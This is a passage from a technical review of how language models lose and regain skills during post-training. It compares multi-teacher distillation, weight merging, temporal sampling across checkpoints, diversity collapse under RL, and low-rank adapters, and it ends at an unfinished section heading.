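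As with the earlier repairs, the quick return to 92.0 is only weak evidence that the mathematical ability had survived. The shorter reasoning is better evidence for suppression, because a model that stops reasoning too early can get problems wrong that it can still solve. A direct test would be to make the damaged model reason for longer, without retraining it, and see whether its score recovers.

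Because four stages followed the distillation, the model could have lost the restored skills again. Yang and colleagues report that RLHF didn't degrade other domains. They applied a small penalty for drifting from the reference model during RLHF, but none in the two earlier RL stages. They stopped long-context RL after about 30 steps because the model's outputs were rapidly getting longer.

The final scores show no large renewed loss. On IFBench, another benchmark of checkable instructions, the model scored 83.1 after instruction-following RL and 82.9 at the end. Its final scores were 92.4 on AIME 2025, 88.2 on the hard prompts in ArenaHard, and 78.7 in creative writing. But the descriptions of the last four stages don't include mathematics or instruction-following scores after each one, so a skill could have fallen in one stage and recovered in the next without the drop appearing in these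 figures.

### Specialists trained in parallel

Developers can start several RL runs from the same checkpoint, one for each domain, and then combine the results, instead of running RL stages in sequence. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which Xiaomi used for its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash.

The team first runs SFT on a broad mixture of data, then trains a specialist for each domain from that SFT checkpoint, using whatever reward suits the domain. The specialists become frozen teachers, and a fresh copy of the SFT checkpoint becomes the student. Each training prompt has a domain label. The student writes an answer, the system sends it to the matching teacher, and the teacher returns its token probabilities. Only the student needs to run after training, whereas a model with routed experts keeps using separate sets of weights.

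Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They compared it with five alternatives:

- mixed RL, which trains on all the domains at once;
- sequential RL, which trains on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering;
- SFT on answers written by the specialists;
- a plain average of the specialists' weights;
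- task arithmetic, a more flexible way of adding weights together.

The table shows what percentage of each specialist's improvement over the SFT checkpoint the combined model achieved in each domain. For example, if the SFT checkpoint scores 50 and the specialist scores 60, a combined model that scores 58 has achieved 80% of the improvement.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
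|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Sequential RL | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Plain average of weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

In sequential RL, the model's mathematics scores fell while it trained on software engineering, and it ended with only 57% of the specialist's improvement. The model learned instruction following first and kept almost all of it through both later stages, so how early a skill is trained doesn't determine how much of it the model loses.

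Distillation also needed far less data than mixed RL. It reached the teachers' level with about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. But training each specialist had already taken between 150,000 and 175,000 answers, so the whole process did not use less data. Its practical advantage is that separate teams can work in parallel and, if one run fails, restart only that run.

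For MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 2.2 points below the teacher on IFBench and 0.8 points below on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Ma and colleagues don't compare the method with the alternatives at this scale.

The student and teacher needed a common starting point. In another run, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model with a different training history. The initial divergence between student and teacher rose from about 0.04 to 0.19 per token. Although this teacher was better at mathematics, the student barely changed on AIME 2025 and fell from 54.5 to 51.6 on AIME 2026. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and both mathematics scores fell below 1%.

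All these results concern skills that had their own teacher and prompts. To keep the table-making habit, a developer would have to add the stage-two checkpoint as a teacher and send it formatting requests, which requires knowing in advance that the habit is worth protecting. Multi-teacher distillation therefore does not protect behaviours that nobody has thought to list.

### Combining models by adding their weights

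Weight merging needs no further training. As Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out in *No Pain, More Gain*, it starts by computing a task vector for each specialist, which is the specialist's weights minus those of the common starting model:

task vector_i = specialist_i − start

merged model = start + a_1 × task vector_1 + a_2 × task vector_2 + …

Each coefficient a determines how much of that specialist's change goes into the merged model. Suppose a model has only three weights, and that training has produced a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist from it:

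| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Coding specialist | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Coding task vector | 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Merged, both coefficients 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

With coefficients of 0.5, the merged model is the average of the two specialists, so it gets only half of the mathematics specialist's change to weight 1 and half of the coding specialist's change to weight 2. With coefficients of 1, it gets both changes in full. Weight 3 is a problem either way because the specialists changed it in opposite directions. Real models have billions of weights, and nobody can predict from the weight values alone how much such conflicts will matter.

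This probably explains why the plain average did badly in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. With three specialists, each change is applied at a third of its strength. Task arithmetic lets the developer choose larger coefficients, and it achieved 86% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 33% for the plain average. But someone has to find good coefficients, usually by testing many candidates.

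The same arithmetic applies when merging is used to repair a model. When the Gnani.AI team averaged their damaged model with its parent, they kept half of the change that the judge training had made to the weights. A score that recovers after merging doesn't show that the skill survived in the damaged weights, because half of the merged model comes from the undamaged parent.

### How much distillation adds to merging

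Distillation's lead in Ma and colleagues' comparison depends partly on how they measured it. The mathematics specialist scored only about nine points higher than the SFT checkpoint, so each point in mathematics counts as 11% of the improvement. Averaging the raw scores over the three domains instead gives 64.9 for distillation, 64.2 for task arithmetic and 63.9 for mixed RL.

Differences on single benchmarks are larger and go in both directions. Mixed RL scored 3.3 points higher than task arithmetic on AIME 2025 but 3.2 points lower on IFBench. In software engineering, distillation was 1.6 points ahead of both, a difference of eight tasks out of the benchmark's 500, each attempted once. The paper gives no error bars. On this evidence, a developer who cares about the average has little reason to prefer distillation, but one who needs a particular skill would have to test each method on that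 skill.

According to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), merging also recovered most of the gains in a study of text specialists, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie and colleagues, 2026). The study reportedly also found that well-tuned distillation on fixed answers did as well as multi-teacher distillation on the student's own answers.

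Chang and colleagues worked with models that take images as well as text. They used five specialists, whose domains ranged from scientific reasoning to finding buttons on a screen, and tested them on 19 benchmarks. They merged the specialists with equal coefficients, then used the merged model as the student for a short distillation.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Common starting model | 58.1 |
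| Starting model after 50 distillation updates | 66.5 |
| Starting model after 200 distillation updates | 67.7 |
| Equal merge, no further training | 67.6 |
| Equal merge after 50 distillation updates | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 70.9 |

The merge alone closed 74% of the gap between the starting model and the best specialists, matching what the starting model reached after 200 distillation updates. Fifty updates on top of the merge raised the share of the gap closed to 92%. The extra 2.2 points are well outside the noise, since re-evaluating the same checkpoint changed the average by at most 0.1 and two runs with different random seeds differed by 0.04.

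Distillation helped most where merging had left the largest gaps. On one visual mathematics benchmark, the merged model was 12.6 points behind the specialist, and distillation raised its score by 7.6 points. Training on the student's own answers also helped in this experiment, contrary to the result reported by Xie and colleagues. The merged model reached 69.8 with this method and 68.6 when trained on fixed answers from the teachers.

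An equal merge closed 74% of the gap here, while a plain average closed only 33% in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the specialists here overlapped. Two of the five came from models that had gone through SFT on several domains, and the specialist for documents scored 68.4 on its own. Averaging preserves a change at full strength if every specialist shares it. In the example, weight 1 would have ended at 1.4 if both specialists had raised it to 1.4. Chang and colleagues also cite *P²-MOPD* (2026), in which an equal merge of text specialists closed less than half of the gap. On the same measure, the merge by Chang and colleagues closed 67%.

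The results also conflict on how much of the teacher's prediction to use. Ma and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student sampled worked slightly better than using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, recovering 94% of the specialists' improvement compared with 91%. Chang and colleagues found that using the sampled token alone gained 0.5 points, while comparing more tokens gained 1.7 to 2.0. A single token gives a noisier estimate of the difference between two models, so it may need more answers to work well. Ma and colleagues used 2,048 answers per update and Chang and colleagues used 512, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

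### Fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned teachers

A specialist's own score is a poor guide to how well it will teach. *TRAIN4MERGE* (Huang, Huang et al., September 2026) compares teachers trained with SFT and with RL. The teachers and students all started from Qwen3.5-9B. The team chose pairs of teachers with similar scores on completing tasks in mobile apps, solving geometry problems and locating items on a screen.

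| Domain | Start | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 17.7 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Geometry | 79.7 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| Screen items | 65.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |

The RL teacher produced the better student every time, even in geometry, where it was four points worse than the SFT teacher. Most of the differences are small, though. The largest, on phone tasks, is 15 more successes in 351 attempts. Huang and colleagues also chose each student's best checkpoint using the same benchmark they reported, which slightly inflates the scores of both sets of students.

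When one student learned from all three teachers, the student of the RL teachers again had the higher average score, 60.0 against 59.0 for the student of the SFT teachers. But the student of the SFT teachers scored higher in geometry, 89.7 against 86.5. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the SFT teacher also scored higher in geometry.

They attribute the general advantage to RL changing the weights less, as Shiromani's measurements also indicate. In the three domains, the RL teachers had moved between 0.20 and 0.37 times as far from the starting weights as the SFT teachers. On the phone tasks, the team also tested a teacher trained with SFT and then RL. It scored the same as the teacher trained with RL alone, but it had moved more than three times as far, and its student scored 21.4, compared with 24.2 for the RL-only teacher's student.

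This supports the idea that distance matters, although three teachers are too few to establish it. Greater initial similarity can't be the whole explanation, because on the phone and screen tasks the RL teacher's most likely tokens overlapped slightly less with the student's at first, and the overlap then rose faster.

Kim and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two kinds of teacher. They trained five specialists from the same 4-billion-weight model and distilled them into a student that also started from that model. They then developed a method that combines merging and distillation, and its results are in the last column.

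| Domain | Teacher's training | Start | Teacher | Student after distillation | Student after repeated merging and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | RL | 59.1 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Instruction following | RL | 24.9 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Law | SFT | 61.8 | 73.4 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| Medicine | SFT | 69.5 | 80.7 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Tool use | SFT | 5.3 | 66.7 | 7.9 | 69.3 |

With ordinary distillation, the student learned nearly everything from the RL teachers and almost nothing from two of the three SFT teachers. Kim and colleagues didn't train both kinds of teacher in the same domain, so the difference could be due to subject matter. Tang and Yang showed that reverse KL passes on facts poorly, and medicine and law depend heavily on facts. But this explanation doesn't fit tool use, where the failure was worst.

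In the combined method, the student starts as an equal merge of the five teachers. The team tests it on validation questions after every 25 updates. Wherever the student has achieved 60% or less of a teacher's improvement, they add 0.3 times that teacher's task vector to the student's weights and continue distilling. The combined method achieved 86.9% of the teachers' improvement on average, compared with 42.8% for ordinary distillation and 53.8% for distillation after an equal merge.

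The timing of the merges affected the result. When Kim and colleagues added the same total amounts at the start and then distilled for the same number of updates, the student reached 79.0%. Adding them after ordinary distillation had finished gave 23.3%. Some merges lowered the student's score at first, but 50 updates later it scored higher than a copy that had continued without the merge. Kim and colleagues suggest that merging brings the student to a point where the teachers can give more useful feedback on its own answers.

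An SFT checkpoint could still be a useful teacher for a model that descends from it. The SFT teachers used by Huang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues had extra training that their students lacked. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the student had already been through the SFT that produced its mathematics teacher, and only the RL stages separated the two. If the distance between teacher and student is what matters, an earlier checkpoint of the student should be one of the easiest teachers to learn from.

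## Skills that appear during a training run and are missing at its end

In multi-teacher distillation, most teachers are the last checkpoints of a stage or of a specialist's training run. An RL run also saves many earlier checkpoints. Developers usually keep the one that scores best on held-out validation questions and discard the others. Since 2025, several teams have found that the discarded checkpoints solve many problems that the chosen one gets wrong. A model may lose skills within a single stage even as its average score rises. Part of this loss is real, but the most striking figures also count many answers that were correct by luck.

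### Temporal forgetting

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, named the effect temporal forgetting. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested distillation teachers.) They used about 4,000 mathematics problems to train three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They trained each model once with GRPO and, separately, once with SFT on correct answers from a larger model, and saved eight checkpoints during training. They tested the checkpoints on four sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

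Their score compares the last checkpoint with all of them together:

temporal forgetting score = share of questions correct at any checkpoint − share correct at the last checkpoint

| Training run | MATH-500, last | MATH-500, any | GPQA, last | GPQA, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 73.8% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.8% | 86.6% | 25.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 55.6% | 73.0% | 26.8% | 72.3% |
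| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 36.2% | 66.0% | 13.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 79.8% | 86.2% | 32.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | 76.4% | 90.4% | 30.8% | 79.8% |

The scores range from 6.4%, for the mathematics model after GRPO on MATH-500, to 56.1%, for the 7-billion-weight model after SFT on GPQA. Li and colleagues define the scores as percentages of all questions, but in their abstract they describe them as percentages of the final checkpoint's errors. As shares of those errors, these two scores would be about 32% and 75%.

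Many answers also alternated between right and wrong. During the GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's answers to 32.3% of the questions in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, changed from right to wrong at least once between consecutive checkpoints. A model that was steadily losing skills would reverse its answers less often.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem throughout training. If each of eight checkpoints makes one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, while the chance that the last one succeeds is 30%. On a benchmark of such problems, the temporal forgetting score would be the difference, about 64%, even though the model's ability never changed.

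Multiple-choice questions inflate temporal forgetting scores because a model can guess the right answer. GPQA has four options per question. If eight checkpoints all guessed at random, each would score about 25%, but at least one would be right on about 90% of questions. All the highest temporal forgetting scores come from GPQA. The 56.1% score is almost no evidence of lost skills, because that model's last checkpoint scored 25.3%, no better than guessing.

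Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, proposed a correction for guessing. They count the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, then subtract the number of such changes they would expect from luck. For questions with k options:

expected changes = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

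The first factor estimates the share of questions that the earlier model gets right by guessing, since wrong guesses are k − 1 times as common as correct ones. The second is the share that the later model gets wrong.

Besides their own training runs, Li and colleagues compared 13 published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On GPQA, an average of 14.8% of questions went from right to wrong. Applying the correction formula to each model, and counting negative results as zero, reduces the average to about 2.3%. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently, so it subtracts too much if they tend to choose the same wrong options. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench don't need the correction because they aren't multiple choice. On those benchmarks, between 2.4% and 19.2% of questions went from right to wrong, though most of the reasoning models still improved overall.

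Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. They note that even the corrected figure may count as forgotten some knowledge that the model still has but no longer uses in its answers.

To reduce the role of luck, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same weights can still give different answers on different computer setups. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running identical models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Each setup adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In one example, the top two candidates for the next token were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another, and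 the rest of the answer changed as a result.

For one reasoning model with 7 billion weights, these differences produced a standard deviation in scores of about 9 percentage points on AIME 2024, or nearly three of its 30 problems. The standard deviation on MATH-500 was about one point. Individual answers probably changed more often than the total scores indicate, because gains and losses cancel out in a total. Doing the calculations in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation.

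Greedy decoding therefore gives one attempt per checkpoint, but that attempt may not be representative. If rounding can change an answer, so can the small weight changes between two checkpoints, even when the model's chance of solving the problem stays the same. Scores also fluctuate during pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) proposes steadying them by averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints or taking a majority vote among their answers.

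*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), a study of image classifiers, included a more direct control for chance. The researchers copied the network before training. At every step they shuffled the weight updates computed for the original and applied them to the copy, so the copy changed by similar amounts but in random directions. The copy forgot no image more than twice, which gave them a baseline for accidental forgetting. A baseline made this way would probably be too low for RL, because Shiromani found that random updates disturb a language model's predictions far less than RL updates of the same size.

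### Spreading the attempts over several checkpoints

A fairer comparison gives the last checkpoint as many attempts as all the checkpoints have together. Li and colleagues made this comparison when they tested Temporal Sampling, their method for using the older checkpoints. It takes a fixed budget of k answers and divides it as evenly as possible among the t most recent checkpoints, which take turns to answer. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability r_j and writes k_j of the answers, then:

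chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − r_1)^k_1 × (1 − r_2)^k_2 × … × (1 − r_t)^k_t

Temporal Sampling, which divides the answers among several checkpoints, can only improve results if the checkpoints differ in their probability of solving a problem. If every checkpoint has a probability of 0.3, eight answers include a correct one 94% of the time, whether they come from one checkpoint or eight. But if an earlier checkpoint solves the problem 40% of the time and the last one never does, eight answers from the last checkpoint are all wrong, while four from each include a correct one 87% of the time.

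The team tested this with eight checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage-point gains over using the last checkpoint alone, with 64 answers per problem in both cases.

| What counts as success | AIME 2024 | AMC | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one answer is correct | over 19 | over 13 | over 4 |
| The most common answer is correct | over 8 | over 7 | over 7 |
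| The answer that a reward model rates highest is correct | over 7 | over 8 | over 1 |

The gains in the top row are useful only to someone who can check which answer is right, which isn't necessary for the gains in the other two rows. All three benchmarks are small, though, and the 19-point gain on AIME 2024 is about six problems.

This is better evidence of real loss than the temporal forgetting score, but it doesn't show what kind of loss occurred. The last checkpoint may have become worse at particular problems, or its answers may have become less varied, so that 64 attempts repeat the same few mistakes. In the second case, raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, might restore some variety without older checkpoints.

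Temporal Sampling generates no more answers than ordinary sampling, but it needs several models. At 16 bits per weight, eight copies of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 112 gigabytes, and a server has to load each of them. Li and colleagues also tried a version that needs less storage. They froze the main weights and trained only an adapter, so they had to store just one copy of the model and eight small adapters. This version also beat the last adapter alone on AIME 2024 and AMC, both at finding at least one correct answer and at majority voting. They tested it only with SFT and left adapters trained by RL for future work.

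### Problems that hundreds of attempts no longer solve

Researchers can largely rule out bad luck by giving each checkpoint hundreds of attempts at every problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a two-in-a-million chance of failing 256 times in a row. For a model that solves it 1% of the time, the chance is less than 8%. If a checkpoint fails all 256 attempts at a problem that an earlier checkpoint solved regularly, its probability of success has almost certainly fallen.

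In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this test while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Some problems that the original model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in the run, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

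The team's explanation is that each problem gets eight attempts per update, and a model that succeeds in one of the eight would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. Further training on that problem therefore can't add to the set of solvable problems, but it can make the model's most common solutions more common and the others rarer. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved a larger share of problems on difficult benchmarks in 256 attempts than the original model did.

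*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which training a model on problems it already solves often lowers the probability it assigns to correct solutions to other problems. The loss is usually partial. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL could still solve most of the problems it could solve at the start. But by step 300, it had lost more problems than it had gained on five of six benchmarks. On one of these, a set of 675 problems, the share it solved within 256 attempts had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

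Repeated failure doesn't show whether a skill has been suppressed or removed, since the model may still be able to carry out a solution that it no longer starts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every valid solution, so they could see which ones the model had stopped finding. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older RL method related to GRPO, and gave each checkpoint 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles.

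Between steps 50 and 275, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions it found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. At step 275, it could still solve only 64% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50.

Zhou and Li then grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". For the openings that the step-275 model rarely chose, only 1.8% of its ordinary attempts produced a valid solution with such an opening. When they supplied the opening, 21.2% of attempts succeeded. Some improvement was inevitable, because an opening gives away part of the answer, but the step-50 model managed only 11.3% with the same kind of help. The later model had become better at completing these solutions even though it had almost stopped choosing their openings, which is strong evidence of suppression.

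Asking the model to use a different method didn't bring back the lost variety, but blending some of its later layers with the weights from step 50 did. The blending raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing single-attempt accuracy. Countdown solutions are short, however. On longer mathematics problems, the trained models also had trouble carrying out the later steps, so the choice of opening explains only part of the loss there.

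### Distilling the checkpoints of one run into a single model

Temporal Sampling needs every old checkpoint each time someone asks a question. *Agentic-OPD*, from a team mostly at Baidu, instead uses the checkpoints as teachers, so developers only have to run one model after training.

The team first measured what a run had lost. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and tested the checkpoints with greedy decoding. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 validation questions correctly, but 4,553 questions, or 62% more, had each been answered correctly by at least three of the 100 checkpoints. The team also found gaps in four other domains, including online shopping and household tasks in text-based simulations.

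Requiring correct answers at three checkpoints excludes isolated successes, but it is a weak requirement when there are 100 checkpoints. If each checkpoint independently had a 5% chance of solving a problem, at least three would solve it 88% of the time. Checkpoints five steps apart probably give similar answers, so the true effect of chance is smaller. Answers must also match the reference exactly, so a question can count as lost when the model has only started to phrase the right answer differently. The 62% figure therefore probably overstates how much the model forgot.

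The distillation method works as follows:

1. The team freezes all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers. The student starts as the checkpoint with the best validation score.
2. They test the student and every teacher on the validation questions, and choose the teacher that solves the most questions the student gets wrong. Questions that stay unsolved, and that the current teacher can't solve either, gradually count for more in later choices.
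3. For each training problem, the student and the chosen teacher both write several answers. The team keeps the problem only if the teacher succeeds more often.
4. The student learns only from its own failed answers to those problems, by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Text returned by the search tool doesn't count towards the loss.
5. After a fixed number of updates, they test the student again and choose the next teacher. They stop when no teacher solves anything that the student misses.

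For example, if the teacher solves a problem in five of eight attempts and the student in two, the student trains on its six failed attempts. Luck can still affect this choice. If the teacher and student each solve a problem half the time, the teacher will score higher in about 40% of such comparisons.

Training also takes a lot of computation because of the filtering. If one in ten of the student's answers passes both filters, the two models must write 20 answers for every one that the student learns from. The team must also store the whole run and test every checkpoint on the validation set.

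On seven question-answering benchmarks, the average score rose by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 7.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Qwen3-4B. In the other four domains, where the team tested only Qwen2.5-3B, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 points. The results below compare the method with alternatives on two of the question-answering benchmarks, using the same GRPO run of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
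|---|---|---|
| Best GRPO checkpoint | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Equal average of checkpoint weights | 42.5 | 35.1 |
| Best merging method without further training | 43.7 | 36.2 |
| Temporal Sampling | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| Merging alternated with more RL | 45.0 | 37.4 |
| Agentic-OPD | 45.4 | 37.9 |
| Agentic-OPD with randomly chosen teachers | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| Agentic-OPD without the filters | 42.7 | 35.3 |

Most of the gain depends on the filters. Without them, distillation from old checkpoints added only about half a point, which fits the earlier finding that an old checkpoint can undo progress if the student imitates it everywhere. Choosing the right teacher also helped. Filtered distillation beat alternating merging with RL by half a point or less, which is too little to say which is better without error bars.

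### How much the student recovered

The team looked more closely at one run with Qwen3-4B, using 2,000 validation questions and 100 old checkpoints. After 20 updates, the student correctly answered 60 questions it had previously missed, but missed 45 it had previously answered correctly, so its accuracy rose only from 55.25% to 56.0%. If each of these 105 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net gain of 15 or more would have occurred about 9% of the time.

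Even this small gain is probably inflated, because the team used the same questions to choose the teachers and to pick update 20 as the best point in the run. They acknowledge that the result isn't an independent test. The gains of 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points are more reliable because they come from separate test sets. Oddly, Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on the Natural Questions test set and 3.0 on HotpotQA, but only 0.75 on validation questions from the same two sources, where selection should have made the gain larger. The closer analysis used checkpoints saved every five steps instead of every ten, but this hardly seems enough to explain the difference.

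Recovery was far from complete on both measures. After the 20 updates, the checkpoint from step 250 could still answer 78 questions that the student missed, more than the student had recovered. Some of those 78 may reflect ordinary variation between similar models, since the checkpoint from step 490, near the end of the run, could answer 57. For the 3-billion-weight model, distillation raised the HotpotQA score by about 9% of its starting value, while the gap between the last checkpoint and the questions solved by at least three checkpoints was 62%. These two figures come from different runs and question sets, but the difference between them is large. Either most of the lost answers were hard to recover, or many had been correct by luck.

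At least one old checkpoint had solved each of the 60 newly answered questions. With 100 checkpoints as teachers, that would probably be true of most questions the student could learn to answer by any method, so it doesn't show that the student was recovering its own past skills. The team could test this with checkpoints from a second RL run that differs only in its random seed. If those taught the student equally well, the benefit would come from having varied teachers, and the student's own history would matter less.

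## Adapters and routed experts that keep earlier behaviour in separate parameters

Distilling an old checkpoint into a model changes the model's weights again, which can damage other behaviours. A developer can instead freeze the existing weights and train only extra ones, so the earlier model stays available unchanged. But the combined model may still behave differently from the earlier one, and extra weights trained for one version of a model may fail on the next.

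### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each of these takes a list of numbers x from the network and multiplies it by a matrix W. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a second term:

output = W x + B A x

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B turns them into a correction to all 4,096 outputs. In practice, developers also multiply the correction by a fixed scaling factor.

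In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report that a rank-16 adapter applied throughout Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes, about 1% of the model. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied overtraining.)

Detaching the adapter leaves W x, which restores the earlier model exactly. No method that overwrites W can guarantee this, and adapters guarantee it only if the developer stores W separately. Some developers add BA into W to make the model run faster, and if they round the result to 16 bits, subtracting BA later may not give back the original numbers.

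If a behaviour disappears when the adapter is attached, the adapter has suppressed it rather than erased it, because W hasn't changed. No probe or relearning test is needed to establish this. But someone who receives only the sum, W + BA, can't detach the adapter, so they can't be sure whether a missing behaviour was suppressed or erased.

### Forgetting while the adapter is attached

Freezing W keeps the earlier model intact, but the combined model can still behave differently. The correction BAx is rarely zero, even on prompts unrelated to the adapter's training data, because A usually maps the input to a nonzero vector. An adapter trained on company documents can therefore change how the model responds to a request for a table.

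Thinking Machines saw this with their company assistant, where an adapter didn't prevent the loss of instruction following and learned less about the documents than full fine-tuning did. They cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), whose title describes the same trade-off more favourably.

How much less an adapter learns than full fine-tuning depends on the training method. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Thinking Machines found that a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after SFT on a large dataset, but by only 6% after on-policy distillation. A developer who puts a large SFT stage in an adapter can detach it later, but the new skill may be weaker than full fine-tuning would make it.

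### Why an adapter can fail on a later model

An adapter can also hold the earlier behaviour. The developer in the running example could train table-making into an adapter at stage two, detach it, train the main weights on mathematics at stage three, and then reattach the adapter. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the main weights have changed since the adapter was trained.

Suppose one layer takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes one score for prose and one for a table. The model uses the format with the higher score. The main weights compute the prose score as 1.5 × x1 + 2 × x2 and the table score as 0.5 × x1. The adapter has rank 1, with A picking out x1 and B adding 2 × x1 to the table score. Now suppose stage three changes only the layers below this one, so that the same requests give this layer different values of x1 and x2.

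| Model | Request | Input (x1, x2) | Prose score | Table score, main weights | Adapter adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage two | Table | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Table |
| Stage two | Prose | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | Prose |
| Stage three | Table | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Prose |
| Stage three | Prose | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.8 | Table |

The adapter's weights are the same in every row, but after stage three it barely responds to requests for a table and responds strongly to requests for prose. Real training is unlikely to swap two signals this neatly, but any change in the inputs will alter the correction to some degree.

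Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, give the same explanation and propose a repair. They run identical text through the old and new models, record each layer's inputs, and fit a linear map that converts the new inputs back into the old ones. They then build this map into A. In the example, replacing A's weights (1, 0) with about (−0.29, 1.32) makes the adapter add 2.0 for the table request and nothing for the prose request, so both answers are right again. With thousands of inputs per layer, a linear map can only approximate the change.

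One experiment moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that also takes images. After further training on ten text tasks, the converted adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for new adapters given the same training. This is weak evidence of how much the converted adapters had kept, because every adapter was trained on the task before testing. The converted adapters also varied in size while the new ones didn't, so the one-point gain may not come from reusing them.

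### Experiments that re-attach old adapters

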